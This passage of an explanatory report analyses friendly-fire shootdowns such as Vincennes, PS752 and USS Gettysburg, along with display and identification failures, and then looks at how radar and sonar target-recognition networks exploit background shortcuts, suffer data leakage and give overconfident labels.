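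The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. But the planners who wrote those procedures had not considered the positions of the Patriot batteries, and the inquiry thought that if they had, the aircraft might have taken a different route. Another procedure covered aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the pilot and navigator could not use it without knowing about the failure.

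Although the software assigned the label, the Patriot crew launched the missile. The inquiry found that they had followed the rules for self-defence, but it criticised the rules themselves and the crews' training, which emphasised quick reactions and had not focused on identifying false alarms. Hawley traces this to a long-standing culture of trusting the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed. But they believed a missile was coming at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

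Their fear was reasonable. The next day, according to the Los Angeles Times, an American F-16 pilot fired a radar-seeking missile at a Patriot battery in Iraq that had locked its radar onto his aircraft. The missile disabled the battery but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board confirms that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one.

### Where the accounts disagree

The two governments published their conclusions about the Tornado on the same day, 14 May 2004, but emphasised different causes. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, said that the Patriot misidentified the aircraft because its transponder had failed. Investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The junior British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament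 that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft, but that no single cause was to blame, and listed the transponder among several contributory factors.

These accounts are compatible, but the British one explains more. The broken transponder was necessary to the sequence, since a reply would have stopped it, but the flight path also had to match the software's criteria. The American account attributes the fault mainly to the British aircraft and leaves out the decision to use criteria that a normal descent could meet.

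The accounts also differ about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. They may be counting from different moments, such as when the symbol appeared and when the system called for a decision to fire. A minute might have been long enough for the crew to call the neighbouring battery or see the aircraft's path change, but in ten seconds they could have done little except accept or reject the label.

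Much less is public about the F/A-18, which a Patriot shot down over central Iraq about a week and a half after the Tornado. The software classified the fighter as a ballistic missile, which is harder to understand in this case because the two normally move so differently. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports a theory by Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a longtime critic of the Patriot. He suggested that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals, which could have produced false targets that the software then associated with real aircraft. He also argued that two of the interceptors had changed course considerably to reach the aircraft, which would fit with the software having aimed them elsewhere.

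Nobody has publicly confirmed Postol's theory. Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, declined an interview with the magazine but replied by email that two of the main shortcomings, the identification of aircraft and the wider picture available to crews, went beyond the Patriot. Raytheon was accurately citing the Defense Science Board, but it omitted the board's third criticism, of the Patriot's own software, displays and operating procedures. The board warned that there was often too little data to determine exactly what had gone wrong.

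Investigators recommended several changes to this process. The Commander-in-Chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to respond to every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, whose poor performance had already been obvious in training exercises, as well as safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control by operators. The Army also wrote new Patriot software to deal with problems from the war. Hawley writes that a later test of that software still produced too many shootdowns of friendly aircraft and too many of the conditions that led to them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks.

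### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters on the morning of 2 March 2026, the day after the Iranian drone killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences fired by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

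Early speculation focused on ground-based missiles. On 3 March, however, people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a single F/A-18. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* found this plausible based on the damage to one of the aircraft but could not confirm it, and the defence publisher Janes called the claim uncorroborated.

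It is not clear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that having it off would have been no reason to fire on them. He said a pilot who gets no friendly reply should then identify the aircraft by eye, and he thought an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. Still, the Kuwaitis had less reason than the Patriot crews of 2003 to assume that any aircraft overhead was friendly, because Iranian aircraft were attacking.

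*Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, an Aktuálně.cz article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says investigators of the shootdown of three American F-15s over Kuwait were examining whether the identification equipment had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned routes, and whether the two sides could communicate. Equipment can fail even in experienced forces. After the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, the navy's investigation blamed failed equipment and rushed training, according to Seck (2025) in *Five minutes of chaos*.

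The investigators do not appear to have published any findings about the F-15Es. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists them as lost to friendly fire but does not say what caused it. There is no public evidence that software mislabelled them. If a Kuwaiti pilot did shoot them down, he may have made the mistake himself, or ground controllers may have directed him toward tracks that they or their software had labelled as hostile.

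## What the display shows the operator and what it leaves out

A synthetic display can draw the same symbol for an aircraft that the radar detected a second ago and for one whose position the software has been estimating for half a minute without a new detection. The symbol also may not show whether the position is accurate to 10 m or 1 km, which sensors contributed to it, or whether one of them has failed. Designers leave out these details to keep the screen readable, and an operator can often call some of them up by selecting a track. But the operator needs a reason to look, and sometimes the system doesn't have the missing information.

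### A weather picture older than its label

Pilots in the United States can see images of rain and thunderstorms from NEXRAD (Next Generation Weather Radar), a network of ground radars. A service provider combines data from many radars into one image, called a mosaic, and sends it to cockpit displays and tablets by radio broadcast or satellite. The display shows an age, such as one minute, next to the image.

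The age shown on a pilot's Nexrad display counts from when the provider created the radar mosaic, so the weather in the picture is always older than that age (AIN's *NTSB Issues Safety Alert for Nexrad Users* (2012)). A pilot could easily take the displayed age for the age of the weather, and the NTSB (2012) warned pilots against this in a safety alert.

According to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, the extra delay arises because it takes time to detect the weather and deliver the data from the radar sites, and because the provider builds mosaics only at intervals. Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* explains that a new mosaic may also contain old data from some of the sites. The data for two storms in the same picture can therefore differ in age, even though the display gives only one age.

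Suppose a radar finishes scanning a storm at 12.00, the provider includes the scan in a mosaic at 12.08, and the mosaic reaches the cockpit a minute later. The display gives the mosaic's age as one minute, but the storm's position is nine minutes old. If the provider builds another mosaic at 12.13 without new data from that radar, and it reaches the cockpit at 12.14, the displayed age is again one minute, but the storm's position is 14 minutes old.

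In extreme cases, the oldest weather radar data on a pilot's display can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age shown. A storm moving at 60 km/h covers 15 to 20 km in that time, so a pilot who tries to pass 15 km in front of it could fly into it. New storms can also form where the display shows clear air.

The NTSB cited two fatal accidents in which the display gave the weather image's age as one minute when it was up to five to eight minutes behind the real weather (ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar*). One was a helicopter crash near Brownsville, Tennessee, in March 2010. The old images may not have caused either accident, since flying close to fast-growing storms is dangerous even with a current image.

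Aviation Week's *Crosscheck digital displays NEXRAD latency* counts 13 accidents in which the NTSB's analysis mentions NEXRAD, eight of them involving loss of control in flight. The count leaves out flights on which the same pictures helped pilots avoid storms, so it is weak evidence of whether the service makes flying more dangerous overall. The writer doubts that any current pilot is unaware of the delay, but a pilot can know that a picture is late without knowing how late it is for a particular storm. The display could help by showing the time of the oldest scan in the area ahead.

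### The airliner's altitude on USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. *Vincennes* shot the airliner down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship had Aegis, an air-defence system that the navy had seldom used in battle. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the system's magnetic tapes with the crew's testimony. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the first missile hit it, but several crew members remembered it descending.

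| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude a crew member remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |
| 8, when the first missile hit | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The remembered figures come from different people, and at least one was a correct reading. Fogarty found that one crew member's figure of 7,800 feet was the aircraft's true altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the aircraft fell into the sea. The man remembered the reading as coming from before the impact.

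The captain and his senior officers watched four screens, each about a metre wide. These could show an aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but not its current altitude. To find that, an officer had to look at a smaller readout on his own console, which listed altitude among about a dozen other details of the selected track. The readout gave no rate of climb, so he had to remember the previous altitude to know whether the aircraft was going up or down.

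The reports that the aircraft was descending came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who announced its range and altitude to the officers over an internal voice circuit. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have misread his readout and swapped the two numbers, or might have given only the range, which others mistook for the altitude.

The figures fit this explanation well. At 12 nautical miles the aircraft was at 12,370 feet, so the range and the altitude in thousands of feet were almost the same number. After that the range fell and the altitude rose. Anyone who mistook the range for the altitude would have thought the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per nautical mile, the rate the coordinator reported. He also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 nautical miles away.

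General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US Central Command, attributed the mistake to fatigue and stress. He relied on a navy medical team that described "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is convinced of a story rejects information that contradicts it. The coordinator was sure that an Iranian F-14 fighter was attacking. Both explanations may be right, because a swapped number would explain the figures and his conviction could have kept him from noticing the swap.

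The captain's main adviser on air threats passed on the reports without checking them. The adviser's own readout would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he told investigators that he "had no reason to doubt them". The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, which his screen was set to follow.

The crew had other evidence of the climb. Radio warnings from *Vincennes* to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles away, crew members also saw the aircraft climbing, and two of them remembered identifying it as a regular airline flight. The captain of *Sides* judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship.

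### How the airliner became an F-14

The crew of *Vincennes* probably first took the airliner for an F-14 because of an IFF reply that came from somewhere else. The ship's identification supervisor used a separate control box that accepted replies only from a range he set by hand. When he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, this range did not move with it, so for almost 90 seconds the box still accepted replies from near the airport.

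The box briefly showed a military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, though nobody identified the aircraft that sent it. Layers of air over the water were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a reply from the ground could have reached the ship.

The main Aegis computer matched IFF replies to tracks, and the only code it recorded for the airliner was of a type that civil aircraft use. But several crew members heard the report of an F-14, and someone attached that label to the track on a large screen. The label was based on a brief reply that the crew had assigned to the wrong aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. Its operators could not tell a large aircraft from a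 small one.

The large screen also misleadingly showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the air corridor was 20 nautical miles wide. The aircraft was three or four nautical miles off the centre, and the captain took this as evidence that it was not an airliner, because the airliners he had seen before usually stayed on the centreline. If the screen had shown the edges of the corridor, the aircraft would have appeared well inside it.

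### What the display errors changed on *Vincennes*

The reviewers disagreed about how much the descent reports mattered. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report and the decision to fire. Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude alone would have determined the decision, because the aircraft was flying directly toward the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that if the captain had relied only on the computer's information, he might not have fired.

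Some later accounts suggest instead that somebody looked up an old track number and read the altitude of another aircraft, which was descending. *Vincennes* first shared the airliner's track with other ships as number 4474, and the number later changed to 4131. At about 06:52 Greenwich time, two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator selected 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away at 11,900 feet.

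The Department of Defense report does not say whether this other aircraft was descending. It finds that no two aircraft shared the number 4131 and rules out a crossover of tracks on the data link. Someone could still have used the old number by mistake. But the coordinator gave ranges of 11, 10 and 9 nautical miles with his descent reports, which fit the airliner and not an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. The swapped numbers therefore explain his reports better.

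The error also reached the public through Crowe, who first said that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). After the inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*). Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF control that would follow the selected track automatically. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

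### The misaligned launcher near Tehran

An officer on *Vincennes* could have found the correct altitude by looking at his readout, but the operator who shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 on 8 January 2020 apparently had no correct direction on his display. Iran had just fired missiles at American positions in Iraq and expected a counterattack. A mobile missile launcher of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, stationed west of Tehran, fired two missiles at the Boeing 737 soon after it took off from the city's international airport, killing all 176 people on board.

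A mobile launcher's radar measures the angle between an aircraft and the front of the vehicle. To calculate a compass bearing, the system also needs to know which way the vehicle is facing:

displayed bearing = angle from the front of the vehicle + vehicle's heading

If the system has the wrong heading, every bearing is wrong by the same amount. Iran's *Factual Report* of July 2020 said the crew had failed to realign the system with north after moving the vehicle, which caused an error of 107 degrees. Iran's final report of March 2021 gave the error as 105 degrees and said the launcher had moved about 100 m (Iran International's *Ukrainian flight shot down misidentified target Iran final report claims*).

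An error of 107 degrees would make an aircraft flying north-west on a course of 305 degrees appear to be flying north-east on a course of 52 degrees. Janes (2020) pointed out that the July report gives 52 degrees in its text but 56 degrees on its map. In either case, the airliner would have seemed to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, when it was really coming from the airport to the south-east.

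At a range of 20 km, an error of 105 degrees would put an aircraft's symbol about 32 km from its real position. But its range, speed and height would still be correct, and the tracks would still be in the right places relative to one another. The display would look normal unless the operator compared it with something whose direction he knew.

### What Canada disputes

In *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the Canadian government's Forensic Team accepted that the launcher's technical specifications were consistent with a misalignment and that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. But it concluded that a misalignment alone should not have led to the shootdown.

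The two governments' accounts differ on how long the operator had to notice the error. Iran said the crew moved the launcher at 4.54 a.m. and kept it on standby until 6.07, five minutes before the airliner departed. If so, the operator had very little time to see other flights appear in the wrong place.

The Forensic Team thought the launcher had probably been operational for about six hours, and that the operator had probably failed either to align it or to correct the alignment. The crew may have needed to align the launcher's navigation system at start-up, but the team could not confirm that the error came from this step.

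If the launcher was operating before 6.07, its crew and their commanders had more opportunities to find the error. Four airliners had left the same airport immediately before PS752, and the misalignment would have shifted their displayed directions in the same way. The rules required the crew to consult their commanders to distinguish airliners from hostile targets, so the Forensic Team thought the commanders should have noticed an error this large.

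Other information could have helped the operator recognise an airliner taking off. Experts the Forensic Team consulted thought he might have fixated on the sector he had orders to watch and paid too little attention to this information. Some versions of the launcher have IFF equipment that can recognise a civil transponder. But according to the Forensic Team, Iran has not explained exactly what the operator did to identify the aircraft.

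Iran's final report gives the launch of the two missiles as the cause of the crash, according to AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure*. Iran said the operator fired without approval, and Canada knew of nothing that contradicted this. Canada also blamed senior officials, who had put air defences on high alert next to an international airport without closing the airspace or warning airlines.

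Neither government was a neutral investigator. Iran denied shooting down the aircraft for three days, and its military was responsible for the launcher. Canada had lost 55 citizens, was seeking compensation, and relied partly on classified information that outsiders cannot check. The misalignment is among the better-supported parts of the account because both governments accept that it probably happened, though they disagree about how much it explains.

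### Failed identification on USS *Gettysburg*

Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's pilot and weapons officer ejected before a missile hit it, and rescuers picked them up. Another missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

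Houthi forces from Yemen had been attacking the ships, so the crew of USS Gettysburg had good reason to expect missiles. According to the navy's investigation, released in December 2025 and quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing intermittently. Sometimes it showed stale information or did not show replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode. At other times it failed to match IFF information with tracks from the network that combines the ships' radar data.

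The crew also had problems with Link 16, the data link over which friendly aircraft report their positions. It had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening, according to Marine Corps Times. It came back more than two hours before the shooting, so the outage can't explain why the crew failed to recognise the jets. But the investigators, quoted by The War Zone, listed a problem with Link 16's position reports among the ship's deficiencies. They also found that a false belief that the link was working properly contributed to the mistake.

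*Gettysburg* had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft that might have filled the gap was having trouble with its own radar. The crew may therefore have had only a short history of the jets' movements.

The crew on duty did not know that the IFF system was not working properly. This matters because a missing reply means something quite different when the ship's own equipment has failed. Suppose that one track in ten is a missile, the rest are friendly aircraft, and 2% of the friendly aircraft fail to answer a working system:

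chance that a silent track is a missile = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 85%

If the ship's equipment can't receive any replies, every friendly aircraft also appears silent, and the chance is only 10%. The track could look the same on the display in both cases. The failures on *Gettysburg* were intermittent, so the true figure that night would have been harder to calculate, but a crew that believed IFF was working would have given too much weight to a track's silence.

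The crew tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and observers on *Gettysburg* thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. But on the carrier, around the time of the shooting, the strike group's legal officer saw "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly aircraft, on what others had identified as a missile. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the strike group's watch officer did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, and *Gettysburg*'s crew either did not hear or ignored calls to stop.

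The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his crew could not help him recover. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group and had not helped plan that night's air strikes on Yemen. Better equipment alone might therefore not have prevented the shooting. But the navy found that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and it says it has spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis.

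The captain, Justin Hodges, left his post about a month later. Marine Corps Times treats his removal as one of the navy's disciplinary measures. The War Zone says only that another captain relieved and replaced him, which could also describe a routine change of command. The navy has not published any individual punishments.

### Three faults that look alike

An operator may be unable to tell whether the system has produced wrong output, someone has misread correct output, or the system has calculated correctly from a faulty input. On *Gettysburg*, the IFF system at times produced wrong output because it failed to match friendly aircraft with their replies. On *Vincennes*, the computer had the right altitude, but people misread it or did not look at it. The Iranian launcher's system probably calculated its bearings correctly from a false heading. All three crews believed a hostile aircraft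 or missile was approaching, and they had no obvious sign of which fault, if any, had misled them.

Each fault requires a different check. On *Vincennes*, a second look at the altitude might have been enough to catch the error. Near Tehran, the operator needed to compare the bearing with something in a known direction, such as an airliner leaving the airport, because rereading the bearing would not have revealed the error. The *Gettysburg* crew could have interrogated an aircraft they already knew was friendly. If they got no reply, they would have known that their own equipment might be at fault.

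A crew with less than a minute to decide may not have time for all these checks. Investigators have more time, but they need a record of what the sensors measured. Fogarty could identify the misreading because *Vincennes* had recorded the airliner's altitude. The Canadian team lacked full access to Iran's evidence and could not confirm how the launcher had lost its alignment.

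## Classifiers trained on radar and sonar data

After the Tornado was shot down, investigators could read the conditions that had led the Patriot's software to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, because engineers had written them. Newer software for automatic target recognition (ATR), which assigns a radar or sonar signal to a class of object, often replaces such conditions with a neural network, a long calculation whose settings come from labelled examples. A network can find patterns that no engineer would think to write down, but some of those patterns have nothing to do with the object.

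### From a signal to a label

A network takes in a grid of numbers, which in radar work is usually an image from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft or satellite collects echoes along its path, and software combines them as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives enough detail to show a single vehicle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides target recognition into detection, which finds possible targets in a large scene, and classification, which names each one. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced a flight test in which software recognised targets at sea in SAR images, which analysts have traditionally done by eye.

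Mine hunters make similar images with sound. A mine on the seabed typically shows up as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it. For passive sonar, the grid is a spectrogram, the same kind of frequency-time picture that sonar operators watch.

Preparing the spectrogram grid removes detail before classification begins. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) uses five-second clips of ship noise recorded near Vancouver. In one version of its spectrograms, each column covers 512 samples at 20,000 samples per second, or about 26 ms of sound, so each frequency band is about 39 Hz wide. These spectrograms can show the beat of a propeller, but they can't separate two tones 0.1 Hz apart, as an operator's display can with ten seconds of sound.

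Every training example also needs a label. Hashemi and colleagues labelled their clips using the identity and position that ships broadcast by radio. They gave a clip a ship's type if that ship was the only vessel within 2 km of the hydrophone, and labelled it as background if no ship was within 8 km. For seabed images, a navy can lay dummy mines in known places or ask experts to mark what they see. If the experts are wrong, the network learns their mistakes.

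The network multiplies and adds the input numbers in many layers, using millions of adjustable weights, and ends with one raw score for each class. During training, software compares the scores with the correct label, changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the correct class's score, and repeats this with the next examples. Engineers then measure accuracy on examples they kept out of training.

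A standard formula, called softmax, turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a class = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

If a vehicle scores 5 as a tank, 2 as a truck and 1 as a bulldozer, the tank's share is 148.4 ÷ 158.5, or about 94%. Displays and reports often call this figure the network's confidence.

The software may also have a cut-off for declining to answer. *Open Horizons* (2025), which tested networks on everyday photographs, uses a common rule in which the software calculates how unfamiliar the input seems, answers "unknown" if the result is above the cut-off, and otherwise names the class with the highest score. As with a detection threshold, someone has to choose the cut-off in advance. With a lower cut-off, the software gives familiar names to fewer strange objects but sends more ordinary ones to a person.

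An engineer can't read a neural network's weights as he could read the Patriot's criteria. No single weight represents a turret or a rate of descent. To find out what the network responds to, he has to experiment, for example by covering part of the image and measuring the accuracy again. Networks are attractive because they can work on images for which nobody has good rules. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), even people need training and experience to tell similar SAR images apart.

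### The ground around the vehicle

Most research on radar classifiers has used MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of images that the US Air Force's research laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. Each small image in the public set has one of ten military vehicles at its centre. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar pointed down at 17 degrees and then classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Networks now classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

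Researchers have suspected for two decades that this figure is misleading. According to Shaya (2026), *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well by using the ground around the vehicles, which was the same in the training and test images. They warned against expecting similar results in real conditions.

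Shaya repeated the test with a modern network. He blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. He then did the same with ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes, which its makers intended to be harder.

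| What the network received | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

For each row, Shaya trained a separate network on images with the same part blanked out. The background-only row therefore shows that the background contains enough information to identify most vehicles, but not that a network given the whole image uses that information, since the vehicle alone would be enough. Earlier experiments that Shaya cites come closer to showing this. When Belloni and colleagues removed the background only from the test images, the accuracy of a network trained on whole MSTAR images fell from 98% to 33%. Blank surroundings might confuse a network that had never seen them, but accuracy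 still fell to between 50% and 60% when Geng and colleagues replaced the background with other ground.

The test on new scenes matters most to an operator. The network was trained on two simple scenes and scored 96.8% on further images from them, but only 22.8% on images from three cluttered scenes outside its training data. Removing most of the background raised the lower score by eight points, but the network still misclassified more than two-thirds of the images. Its reliance on the background therefore explains only part of the loss, and a network that made no use of the background might still fail in a new place.

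Training first on many other radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that had learned general features from about 180,000 SAR images. It beat the ordinary network by about six points on the background alone, but scored only 16.8% in new scenes. An official comparison had ranked the two networks in the opposite order in new scenes, so Shaya draws no conclusion about which is better there. The two networks matched each other on whole MSTAR images, so someone choosing between them on that standard score would have seen no difference.

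### The same ship in training and testing

Ship-noise classifiers have a similar weakness. A vessel passing a hydrophone for ten minutes produces 600 one-second clips, all with the same engine and propeller and much the same water. If researchers randomly assign 80% of the clips to the training set, about 96% of the test clips will have an immediate neighbour in it. Because of this overlap, which researchers call data leakage, the network can score well by recognising the individual ship, or even the recording, without learning how tugs differ from tankers.

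Hashemi and colleagues measured how much leakage had inflated the scores. They trained the same type of network twice on each of three collections, once with the recordings split at random and once with all of each ship's recordings in either the training set or the test set.

| Collection | Accuracy with random division | Accuracy with ships kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| VTUAD | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| DeepShip | 71.0% | 58.8% |
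| UniqueShip | 82.6% | 66.5% |

VTUAD's published split gives 89.3%, so anyone using it as supplied would get the inflated figure. The fall to 41.6% is probably also due to the small number of ships in the data. This version of VTUAD contains only 93, five of them tankers, so a network that cannot train on the test ships has very few tankers to learn from. UniqueShip, which Hashemi and colleagues built to avoid leakage, has 3,175 ships in the version used here, and the score on it still dropped by 16 points.

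Recording new ships improves a classifier more than making more recordings of the same ones. In experiments, doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by about one. A navy that records the same few submarines for years may therefore improve its classifier less than it would expect from the hours recorded.

A classifier can also score well by recognizing the recording equipment rather than the ship. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) tested whether a network could tell that two recordings came from the same ship. Its measure, AUC, is the chance that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ShipsEar, a widely used Spanish collection, the network scored 0.857 when the non-matching recordings could come from another collection.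 Most of its advantage over guessing came from the site and equipment, which two ShipsEar recordings shared whether or not they were of the same ship. When the network could not use those similarities, the score was 0.30 lower, or about 0.56.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a published score has this fault. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026) used a ready-made version of ShipsEar that doesn't identify which clips came from the same recording, so the researchers could not rule out leakage.

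Dividing recordings by date is closer to how a navy would use a classifier, because it can only train one on past recordings. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) trained on DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 and tested on later ones. Almost 60% of the test samples came from new ships. The rest came from ships in the training data, which is also realistic because some ships return. The useful figures for an operator would be separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar ships.

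### New angles, new seabeds and new equipment

When a radar views a vehicle from a steeper angle, the shadows in the image get shorter and different parts of the vehicle reflect most strongly. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some angles and tested them at others, always with 230 training images per vehicle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, though he didn't test whether a much larger collection would.

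The aircraft's software has access to the radar's angle, so it could detect this risk without analyzing the image. Shaya suggests that the software find the training angle nearest to the radar's angle for each possible vehicle and pass the image to an analyst if the two angles are far apart.

For mine hunters, the seabed varies as well. In material published by Latent AI, one of the companies working on the problem, an official of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said that the Red Sea's floor does not look like Hawaii's and that the software has to adapt. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, describes the algorithms' performance as degraded and seeks ones that adapt. The navy has responded by retraining its models more often. At an exercise in late 2023, it cut the time for updating the models on its underwater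 drones from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that the work has since received more money and expanded beyond mines. Faster updates shorten the time a crew must work with an outdated model, but the speed of an update does not measure the new model's accuracy.

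Some learned features carry over to new waters. *BenthicDINO* (2026) describes a network that learned from side-scan sonar images of natural seabed off Catalonia, with no shipwrecks in them. Researchers then kept those features fixed, added a small trainable part, and had the network outline shipwrecks in images from a different sonar in a different place. It scored 0.423, second among seven models, on a measure that divides the area shared by the predicted and true outlines by the total area either covers. Several networks trained entirely on the shipwreck images scored between 0.283 and 0.411. The learned features evidently remained useful with a new sonar, but 0.423 is a poor score, and the other networks' low scores suggest that the task itself is hard.

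### Confident answers about unknown objects

Softmax compares the known classes only with one another. Suppose a completely unfamiliar object scores −5, −8 and −9, where the earlier vehicle scored 5, 2 and 1. The object fits every class far worse, but the differences between the scores are the same, so softmax again gives the tank 94%. If the software shows only the shares, an operator can't tell these two cases apart.

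*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, explains that developers commonly rejected unknown objects by setting a minimum share, assuming these objects would get low shares in every class. But the range of objects a network has never seen is vast, and some will resemble a known class. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, report that networks often classify such objects with unjustifiably high confidence. Their work concerns classifiers in general, but a fishing boat that sounds like a submarine would pose the same problem. Methods that examine the network's internal values can reject more unknown objects, but they still need a cut-off, and nobody can test it on every object the sea may contain.

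Shaya found that filling a gap in the training data for only some vehicle types can make networks worse at recognizing the rest. He trained networks on images taken at 15 degrees and tested them at 60. When no vehicle type had training images at 60 degrees, the networks got 22.4% right. He then added images at 60 degrees for 30 of the 40 types. Accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the networks labeled almost 90% of the images of those ten as one of the 30 types. They had apparently learned to associate the look of a steep image with the types they had seen at that angle. They got 68.6% right on the 30 types, so a user could reasonably have thought that they worked at 60 degrees.

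Shaya calls these wrong answers confident, but he counted labels, not confidence scores. His networks also could not answer "unknown". A good confidence cut-off might have caught some of the errors, but the experiment does not show how many.

An enemy can also try to cause such errors deliberately, by changing what the sensor receives so that the network gives the wrong label.

### Dividing sonar images between people and software

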